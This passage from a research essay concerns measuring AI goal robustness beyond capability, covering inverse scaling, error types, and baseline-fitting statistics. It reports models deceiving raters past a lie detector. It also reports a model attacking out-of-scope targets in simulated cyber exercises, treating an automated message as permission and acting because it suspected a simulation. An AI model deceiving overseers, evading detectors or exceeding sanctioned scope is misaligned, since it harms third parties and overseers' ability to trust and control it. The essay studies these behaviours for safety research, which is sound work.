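A supporter of alignment research could object that a benchmark's correlation with capability doesn't matter. We need both goals and skills that hold up in new situations, and in goal misgeneralization only the skills do. Ren and colleagues list this among the "dubious" intuitive arguments for working on alignment. They reply that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. They also argue that a safety property that tracks capability will probably improve in later models anyway, so researchers should work on problems that scale won't solve.

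Anyone who makes the reply about edge cases concedes much of the objection. MT-Bench scores the quality of answers in 80 conversations, so it is more like testing a CoinRun agent on ordinary levels than on levels where the coin has been moved. Its 78.7% correlation is therefore weak evidence about goal misgeneralization in either direction.

The argument about priorities is reasonable, but it depends on the trend continuing and on models improving enough before they cause harm. A property can improve with every generation and still be too weak when developers deploy a model. Ren and colleagues point out that the growth in capability that raises truthfulness scores also raises the risk of misuse, and they don't claim that more capable models are safer overall.

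Ren and colleagues' figures describe open models available by mid-2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, before today's reasoning models and long-running agents. They advise rechecking the correlations as developers adopt new training techniques, since a technique can change how closely a benchmark correlates with capability. Applying the 2024 percentages to a 2026 model without rechecking them would be a mistake.

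### Tasks that got worse with scale

Some scores fall as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that it drew 99 submissions and that 11 won prizes after tests on several developers' models. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. One winning task tests which of two rules a model follows when its examples fit both. The prompt gives examples of good bets that won and bad bets that lost, then asks whether another bet was worth taking when its outcome did not match its odds. The examples fit both "judge by the odds" and "judge by the result", and larger models were worse at judging by the odds. On several of the prize tasks, the PaLM models got worse with size and then better again at the largest sizes. GPT-4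 still failed an example from another task by fixing a spelling mistake that the prompt had told it to copy. On a task where models had to ignore instructions hidden in their input, performance first improved with size and then declined. A trend among small models may therefore reverse in larger ones.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

The benchmarks discussed so far measure how often models fail. Hägele and colleagues studied the type of error, using the distinction described earlier between bias (error that repeats) and variance (error that changes between attempts). They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires.

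Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. It rose sharply when a model spontaneously reasoned for longer than it usually did on a problem, while giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced it only modestly. Combining several attempts also reduced it, but an agent whose actions can't be undone may get only one attempt.

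As noted earlier, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy tasks but not on hard ones. Even where variance's share of the error rises with size, the larger model need not behave erratically more often. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.50, with 0.30 from bias and 0.20 from variance, and a large model has an error of 0.20, with 0.08 from bias and 0.12 from variance. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 60% although both kinds of error have fallen. The measure excludes total error by design, so we also need the error rate to compare models of different ability.

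Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They think this makes it relatively more important to study reward hacking (scoring well in unintended ways) and badly specified training goals. They acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals.

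Another problem is that an agent can vary between attempts and still be coherent within each one. An agent might face the same situation 100 times, carry out a careful plan towards the wrong goal in 29 runs, and behave as intended in the other 71. If each wrong run counts as an error of 1, the total error is 0.29, the squared bias is 0.29² = 0.084 and the variance is 0.206. Error-incoherence, the variance's share of the total error, is 71%, so the failures count as mostly inconsistent even though the agent pursued a single aim in every bad run. Safety researchers would worry about those 29 runs whatever the agent did in the others.

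### Deception that gets past a detector

A safety trend can also come from the combination of a model and a safeguard. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI study, tested a way to stop models learning to deceive the people who rate their answers. A lie detector reads a model's internal activations and flags suspicious responses. A trusted but expensive reviewer judges the flagged responses, and a cheap reviewer, who is easier to fool, judges the rest. The model then trains on these judgements.

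The group set the detector to catch 99% of the deceptive responses in the training data. After training, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The rate also tended to fall with size in Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though with more noise at lower detector settings.

Larger models may deceive less, or the detector may work better on them. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that honest and deceptive responses are easier to tell apart in the activations of larger models. They had also expected effects in the other direction, because a larger model can exploit a reviewer's blind spots more effectively.

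The published figures could arise without any gain in honesty, as some invented rates show. If the small model deceives in 40% of its responses and the detector misses 85% of those, 34% of all responses contain undetected deception. If the large model deceives in 50% and the detector misses 28% of those, the figure is 14%. Reporting how often each model deceives, separately from how often the detector misses it, would show which rate changed. The miss rate after training must be well above 1%, because a detector that still caught 99% of deceptive responses could not have left 34% or 14% of all responses deceptive and undetected. Such a miss rate is plausible because the 99% setting applies to the training data, not to what the trained model writes.

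Even if the trend came entirely from better detection, it would help developers, because fewer lies would get through. But it would then be weak evidence about what larger models are inclined to do. The method also depends on familiar data. When the group used detectors trained on other datasets, undetected deception stayed about the same but false alarms increased. With the setting at 90%, the original detector flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama, while the transferred ones flagged 3.7% to 14%. For Qwen, the rate rose from 1.9% to at least 43%, which would send much of the honest material to the expensive reviewer.

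### Attempting an action and finishing it

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that seems to point the other way. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two older models attacked outside software projects that nobody had asked them to touch during simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise named the systems that the model was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to be open, apparently by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so nothing real was at risk.

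Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra reached the most severe stage in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5, the older model, faced fewer scenarios. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would probably have blocked much of this behaviour in ordinary use.

Finishing such an action takes both the inclination to try and the skill to succeed. If i is the chance that a model tries and f is the chance that it finishes once it has started, then

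completion rate = i · f.

Astra's rate is about 4.6 times Sol's, and very different values of i and f could produce that gap. The values in the table are invented.

| | Sol: i | Sol: f | Astra: i | Astra: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only skill differs | 35% | 18% | 35% | 83.4% |
| Only inclination differs | 7% | 90% | 32.4% | 90% |

Both rows give 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra. Controlling for capability would remove the whole increase in the top row and none of it in the bottom row.

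There is good evidence that Astra is much more skilled than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that, in a separate AISI test on a well-defended simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also found that Astra did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard cybersecurity challenges, though on most of the medium and hard ones both models failed.

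Skill also affected completion rates in the simulated exercises. Souly and colleagues saw models get stuck at an intermediate step until their budget ran out, so they treat the completion rates as lower bounds. A larger budget might raise both models' rates, but not necessarily by the same factor.

Other results show that inclination matters. On ten scenarios where Astra had gone out of scope the most in early testing, it reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Astra had the same skills in both versions, so skill can't explain the drop. The sentence changed what Astra chose to do, or what it took to be allowed. Because this comparison covers only one model, it doesn't show how much of the gap between Astra and Sol comes from inclination.

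In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received only an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A count of completed actions leaves out these requests, and a person there to refuse them might have stopped some of the attacks.

Capability can also change what a model decides to do. Astra remarked more often than the older models on signs that its environment was simulated, and it sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues say this may partly explain the increase, but they can't be confident. They also note that Astra attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the simulation errors it claimed to have found did not exist. If noticing a simulation makes a model more willing to act, that effect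 of capability is part of i, so dividing by f would not remove it.

OpenAI reports the opposite trend in its own tests of browsing and workplace settings, where Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or getting around controls. Both results could be right, since a model might respect limits in an office task that it ignores in a hacking exercise. The choice of test can therefore determine whether the newer model looks better or worse, even before anyone controls for capability.

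Researchers could control for capability in AISI's design by running the same simulations with explicit permission to attack the outside targets and recording how often each model finishes. This would estimate f, much as tuning on the target data estimated ability in GENIES. Researchers could also compare how often each model takes its first step with effects outside the exercise, which Souly and colleagues already record. This rate depends less on the skill needed to finish, but skill still matters, because a weak model may never notice that attacking the outside target could solve the exercise.

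## How could robustness beyond the capability baseline be measured?

Excess goal robustness is the intended-goal behaviour left over once a model's competence is accounted for. Measuring it takes tests that separate the two goals, an independent estimate of competence, and ordinary models to compare against. Existing studies supply most of these parts, and they fit together in six steps:

1. Build distinguishing tests.
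2. Build control tests with the same surface changes, in which both goals call for the same behaviour.
3. Sort every run into one of three outcomes: intended goal, proxy goal or incompetence.
4. Train a family of ordinary models of several sizes, without any technique meant to improve their goals.
5. Fit a baseline that predicts how often an ordinary model of a given competence pursues the intended goal.
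6. Report how far each model is from the baseline, with an interval for the uncertainty.

### Building the tests

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* is the best template for the first two steps. In one of its mazes, a simulated mouse should find cheese that usually lies on a dish, so "go to the dish" is the proxy goal. One program generates levels with the cheese on the dish, and another puts the two in separate places. The experimenters mix training levels from both programs in a known proportion, so they know how much evidence against the proxy each agent has seen.

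After training, they scored each agent on the intended goal in levels where the intended and proxy goals agree, and on both goals in 256 levels where the goals mostly conflict. The proxy scores suggest that agents that found little cheese could still navigate but were pursuing the wrong goal.

These scores don't show that an agent can reach cheese wherever the test puts it, because the levels where the goals agree look like ordinary training levels. A stricter design would match controls to each test level. If the cheese is at spot A and the dish at spot B, one control would put both objects at A, and another would put both at B. An agent that passes both controls can reach either spot in that maze, so poor navigation would not explain why it goes to the dish when the objects are apart.

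An agent that can't see cheese would also pass both controls, by following the dish. This could easily happen here, because the experimenters encoded the dish six times in the agent's input and the cheese only once, to produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. A third control with cheese and no dish would catch such agents. An agent that fails it may be unable to see the cheese or may not pursue it. A little tuning on cheese-only levels would help tell which.

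Matched controls don't work for every proxy. In another of the mazes, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner and the proxy is the corner itself, so any level with the cheese elsewhere also separates the goals. The study includes a partial substitute, an agent trained only on levels with the cheese in a random place. Its score shows roughly how well a network of that design can do on the test.

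Even a good agent scores below the maximum on that measure, because the program places walls at random and they sometimes cut off the cheese. This happens in about 18% of the controls, where the cheese is in the corner, but only about 7% of the distinguishing tests, where it is elsewhere, since a corner is easier to block. A perfect cheese-seeker would therefore succeed on about 82% of the controls and 93% of the distinguishing tests. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.13, which would mean that the agent pursues the cheese in 113% of its competent runs. Experimenters can avoid this by using a standard shortest-path calculation to find and discard the unsolvable levels.

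### Making the tests easy

Competence matters less if the tests are easy enough for every model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to measure propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as avoiding risk. Its multiple-choice questions are simple enough that skill doesn't limit success. Each question has two options that attract models with opposite biases and a third that no strongly biased model should choose.

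The share of answers that go to the third option can be used to estimate how often a model guesses. Suppose a model picks the intended option 60% of the time, the proxy option 34% and the third option 6%. If it picks the third option only when guessing, and guesses each option equally often, then guesses also account for 6 points of each of the other two. Subtracting them leaves 54 and 28, so the model picks the intended option in 54/82, or 66%, of the answers it didn't guess. Without this correction, the figure would be 60/94, or 64%.

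Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also vary how much a model loses by following a bias. In their example, a model must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference leads to that mistake. Similar tests could measure how strongly a model pursues a proxy goal, for instance by placing a coin one step off an agent's path in some levels and thirty steps off it in others.

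They model the chance of success on an item as

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), θ is the strength of the model's propensity, and l and u are the limits of the band in which that propensity leads to success. The number a sets how sharply success falls off outside the band, and A scales the peak to 1. If u is infinite, the last factor disappears and the formula becomes the usual one for ability, in which more is never worse. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that ability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

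Easy tests show what a model prefers only when both goals are within easy reach, and the model might behave differently on a task that takes hours of planning. Harder tests need the control for competence.

### Sorting the runs

Runs in the dish maze are easy to sort because an episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. In the corner maze, an episode ends only when the mouse finds the cheese or after 128 steps, so an agent can visit the corner first and still collect the cheese. The experimenter has to decide in advance how to count such a run, for example by which target the agent reached first.

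The study's third task, in which the mouse uses keys to open chests, has no clear proxy outcome. Its conflicting levels have ten keys and three chests, and the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. The researchers report the average number of keys an agent holds, because holding more than three suggests that it overvalues them. To sort these runs into three outcomes, an experimenter would have to set a threshold, and the result could depend on which one they chose.

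Language models raise the same problem. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, present a benchmark for emergent misalignment, which narrow, flawed fine-tuning can cause. Two language models grade each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for a specific behaviour, such as deception. An answer counts as coherent above 50 and as misaligned below 30, and the benchmark counts misaligned answers only if they are coherent. They also check whether the models rank in the same order under other thresholds, three for coherence and five for misalignment.

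The misalignment rate also depends on whether refusals count toward the total. If a model gives 100 coherent answers, of which 40 are refusals and 15 are misaligned, the rate is 15% with refusals included and 25% without them. Domingues and colleagues include refusals where refusing is the safe response, as with requests for dangerous information, and exclude them where the question has a correct answer.

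For twelve of its thirteen fine-tuning datasets, the benchmark has a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones, using the same settings and random seed. The controls scored close to zero for bad behaviour, which would not have happened if the test questions themselves provoked it. A goal test could use the same kind of control by comparing an agent with an otherwise identical one whose training included enough distinguishing levels to teach the intended goal.

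### Training the ordinary models

The family of ordinary models should share everything except size. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* uses this design, with four language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The maze experiments use a single network design, but adding a range of sizes would take little compute compared with the study's main experiments, which took 1,200 hours. An ordinary training run in the simpler mazes takes about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor, so five sizes with eight runs each would take about 27 hours, though the larger networks would take longer.

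Experimenters need models of the same size that differ in competence. If only size varied, the baseline would include any improvement in goals that comes with size. Shi and colleagues obtained a wide spread of accuracies by training image classifiers on fractions of the data. An experimenter could do the same with agents, fit the baseline to the small ones, and check whether larger agents of equal competence are above it.

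This approach may change an agent's goal as well as its skill. An agent trained on a tenth of the levels also sees a tenth as many distinguishing ones. Training length can change goals too, since much longer training made agents in the dish maze slightly more likely to go for the cheese.

The comparison also depends on when the models are tested. In the reasoning experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model got worse before it recovered and improved broadly, while the smallest model improved little or got worse on every benchmark, even late in training. Someone who compared the models early could have concluded that the largest one generalized badly. If experimenters set a rule for choosing each model's checkpoint by its score on familiar data, and do so before looking at the goal tests, they at least can't pick the checkpoint that gives the result they want.

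The share of training levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy also has to be chosen carefully. With none, every agent may follow the proxy, and with 10%, every agent may go for the cheese. In either case, the sizes would look the same. Training networks of every size on the full range of shares from the maze experiments would show how large a share each size needs before it stops following the proxy, which would be a second measure of robustness.

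### What should measure competence?

The baseline needs a measure of competence for its horizontal axis, and there are four main candidates.

| Measure of competence | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the training distribution | Cheap, and standard in image research | Hardly varies among good agents, and omits skills that only the test needs |
| Score on control tests | Measures skill under the same surface change | An agent can pass by following the proxy |
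| Accuracy after tuning on the test distribution | Measures ability at the test itself | Tuning can teach a skill that the model lacked |
| Average score on general benchmarks | Available for almost any language model | May have little to do with the skill the test needs |

The choice of capability axis can decide the result. Suppose two agents both succeed on 95% of training levels. The first succeeds on 60% of the control tests and reaches the intended goal on 36% of the distinguishing tests. The second succeeds on 90% and reaches the intended goal on 54%. If the training score is the axis, the agents look equally competent and the second looks 18 points more robust. If the control score is the axis, both agents pursue the intended goal in 60% of competent runs, so the second agent's apparent gain in robustness is a gain in skill.

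Control scores seem the best default for agents, as long as the controls are well matched. Their main flaw is that any success on a control is counted as competence, even when the agent succeeds by following the proxy. The cheese-only control reduces this problem, but its levels also look less like the real test.

In GENIES, "target-tuned capability" is a model's accuracy after tuning. A larger model may learn more from the same examples, so this measure could overstate its ability before tuning. Clymer and colleagues suggest tuning every model on the same varied set of instructions instead of on each narrow test, which would reduce the chance that a model learns a trick specific to the test.

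The performance of the maze agent trained only on distinguishing levels is a related measure. Because that agent starts from scratch, its performance shows what a network of that size can learn rather than what the agent under study can already do, so it gives a ceiling on ability.

General benchmarks work well for detecting broad damage to a model's abilities. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses them to compare training interventions that led to different rates of misalignment. It averages eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, and most scores stayed within a narrow band, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the differences in misalignment. The average could still hide the loss of one skill that matters for a particular goal test.

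A general score used as a baseline may predict very little about propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, compares its results with LMArena scores, which are based on which answers users prefer, and reports that the two are largely unrelated. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, had a much lower propensity than most of the models ranked above it. A line fitted to such data is nearly flat, so each model's residual is almost the same as its raw propensity score minus the average, and controlling for capability changes little.

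This could mean that ability doesn't affect the propensity, or that LMArena doesn't measure the ability that does, such as skill with a certain tool. The ranking also reflects alignment to some degree, because users prefer helpful and honest answers. Ren and colleagues counted the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, among their safety benchmarks. If the capability axis includes part of what the experimenter wants to measure, the residual leaves that part out.

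### Fitting the baseline

Image researchers fit a straight line on logit axes, but for goals this can give a wrong answer even with perfect data. Suppose four ordinary models of increasing size succeed on 50%, 70%, 85% and 95% of control tests, and their competence is the same on distinguishing tests. Every model pursues the intended goal in 60% of its competent runs, so g is 0.6 and never changes. A fifth model, also with 95% competence, pursues the intended goal in 80% of competent runs. A line through the first three models is approximately

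logit(intended) = 0.51 · logit(control) − 0.82.

| Model | Control success | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Prediction of the logit line | Residual | Intended share of competent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 30.7% | −0.7 | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 42% | 28% | 40.5% | +1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 85% | 51% | 34% | 51.7% | −0.7 | 60% |
| 4 | 95% | 57% | 38% | 66.5% | −9.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 95% | 76% | 19% | 66.5% | +9.5 | 80% |

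The line fits the first three models well, with an R² of 0.986, but the fourth falls 9.5 points below it. Someone who trusted the line would conclude that the largest ordinary model is worse at pursuing the intended goal, although its preference matches the others'.

On the logit line, success approaches 100% as competence does. That can't happen here, because a perfectly competent model with g = 0.6 would still follow the proxy 40% of the time. Refitting the line to include the fourth model reduces the error, but the new line still predicts 59.3% for a model that scores 57%.

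The intended share of competent runs avoids the problem. It is

c · g / c = g,

or, in terms of what the experimenter observes, intended runs divided by the sum of intended and proxy runs. It is 60% for all four ordinary models and needs no line. If ḡ is the share for ordinary models, the baseline is

β(c) = ḡ · c,

and a model's excess goal robustness is

c · g − ḡ · c = c · (g − ḡ).

For the fifth model, this is 0.95 × (0.80 − 0.60), or 19 points. The excess measured from the logit line is 9.5 points, half the real excess.

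It makes sense to report both the share and the excess because they measure different things. A model with 20% competence that always pursues the intended goal has a share of 100% but an excess of only 8 points, because it rarely achieves anything. A model with 95% competence and the same share has an excess of 38 points.

Dividing by competent runs can also mislead, because a weak model's competent runs are mostly on easy levels. Suppose every model pursues the intended goal in 70% of competent runs on easy levels and 40% on hard ones. A small model that can only manage easy levels would score 70%, while a large model with equal numbers of competent runs on easy and hard levels would score 55%. The large model's goals would look worse, although it pursues the intended goal at the same rate as the small model on the levels both can handle. Comparing the two models only on levels where both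 pass the matched controls would remove the difference.

The formula β(c) = ḡ · c also assumes that ordinary models of the same size have the same share ḡ at every level of competence. Experimenters can check this with the undertrained models in the family. If the share rises with competence at a fixed size, the baseline should be a curve fitted to that rise. Accidental successes also need a correction, such as the invisible coin in CoinRun.

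### Using more than one test

A model with a clear excess on one distinguishing test may have none on another. Boglioni and colleagues found a similar inconsistency between ordinary OOD tests, as described earlier, by correlating the gaps between actual and predicted accuracy. The gap for an OOD dataset d at checkpoint t of a fine-tuning run is the residual

e_t(d) = OOD accuracy_t(d) − f_d(ID accuracy_t),

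where f_d is a fitted curve. The partial correlation of two datasets is the ordinary correlation of their residuals over the checkpoints:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr( e(d₁), e(d₂) ).

This removes the part of the agreement between two tests that comes only from the model getting better at the task. The effect can be large. If the fits are straight lines, the partial correlation is

(r₁₂ − r₁ · r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)),

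where r₁₂ is the raw correlation between the two OOD tests and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with ID accuracy. Suppose two OOD tests correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.9 with ID accuracy. The partial correlation is (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.21. The two tests seemed to measure nearly the same thing, but most of their agreement came from general accuracy.

Boglioni and colleagues found little difference between using straight lines and more flexible curves. They worked within individual training runs, so differences in model size can't explain the results. They recommend using several OOD datasets for any claim about generalization.

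An excess in the cheese maze is therefore weak evidence about goals involving coins, keys or an office assistant's instructions. An experimenter could build several distinguishing tests with different proxies, calculate each model's excess on each test, and correlate the excesses across models. High correlations would suggest a general tendency to learn intended goals, and low ones would suggest that each excess is specific to its test.

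Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had more success carrying results from one test to another. The propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But they had deliberately pushed their models towards one bias or the other, which creates larger differences than ordinary training is likely to produce. They also looked for a single named tendency, such as risk aversion, on tasks where it affects behaviour. It is an open question whether "learns the intended goal" is a tendency of this kind.

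A single score can also hide differences between models. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways. Averaging the excess over several goal tests would have the same drawback.

### Statistical pitfalls

Some of the uncertainty comes from the number of test levels. With 500 control levels and 500 distinguishing levels per model in the invented example, the fifth model's excess of 19 points has a 95% interval of about ±4.6 points. The share is less certain for weak models, because fewer of their runs count. With 500 levels, it is accurate to about ±6 points for a model with 50% competence and ±4 for an ordinary model with 95%. Domingues and colleagues drop a behaviour from a comparison if fewer than 100 test items remain.

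Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce agents with different goals, and testing one agent on more levels doesn't reduce this uncertainty. If three runs of the same model have shares of 50%, 60% and 70%, their mean is 60%, with a 95% interval of about ±25 points, which is wide enough to include the fifth model's gain. Eight runs with the same spread would narrow the interval to about ±8 points.

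Real spreads across training runs can be larger. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model three times on 128 examples, and its accuracy on one OOD dataset was 81.8% ± 24.8. The maze study reports averages over several seeds with standard errors, but the emergent misalignment benchmark uses only one fine-tuning run per model and dataset. It covers enough models and datasets to support broad comparisons, but a difference between two models could be due to the seed.

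Using few model sizes makes the baseline uncertain, since a straight line through three points leaves only one degree of freedom to estimate its error. In the invented example, the standard 95% interval for the fourth model's predicted score runs from 22% to 93%. The observed 57% is well inside it, so reporting the interval would have prevented the false conclusion, but almost any real change would also fall within an interval that wide. Size is also an imperfect guide to competence. After fine-tuning on 128 examples, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 61.2% on familiar data, while the 7-billion one scored 75.1%. Plotting results against parameter count alone would miss that the smaller model was more competent.

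**Noise in the competence score.** Least squares assumes that the horizontal axis is exact. If competence is measured with error, the fitted line is too flat, by the factor

λ = V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of true competence among the ordinary models and N is the variance of the measurement error. On the logit scale, N is roughly 1 / (n · p · (1 − p)) for a model that succeeds on a fraction p of n control levels. With 100 levels and p = 0.9, N is about 0.11. If V is 0.5, λ is 0.82, and a true slope of 0.9 comes out as 0.74.

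A line that is too flat predicts too little for the strongest models, which are usually the largest. A model 1.5 logits above the average would appear to exceed its prediction by about 0.24 logits, or 6 points if its intended-goal success is near 50%. This apparent excess goal robustness would come entirely from the short control test. With 1,000 control levels, the error shrinks to less than a point. The intended share of competent runs avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a fitted line.

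**Shared lineage.** Many published models are variants of the same few base models, and they may inherit the same goals and the same mistakes. Checkpoints from one training run are even more alike. If m models in each family have a correlation r with one another, then n models carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent ones. Forty models from five families of eight, with r = 0.8, are worth about six. Resampling individual models to estimate the uncertainty of the baseline, as Taori and colleagues did for image classifiers, would give an interval that is too narrow here. Resampling whole families would be better, although five families are few for that too.

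**Fits beyond their range.** The error in the invented example arose because the fourth model was more competent than any model used to fit the line, which is the usual risk in studies of scale. One remedy is to test earlier checkpoints of the large model, or versions trained on less data, whose competence falls within the fitted range. If these versions lie on the smaller models' baseline and only the fully trained one departs from it, the experimenter still can't tell whether its goals changed or the baseline bends at high competence. Making navigation harder in the distinguishing tests would lower every model's competence and bring the fully trained model back within the others' range without altering it.
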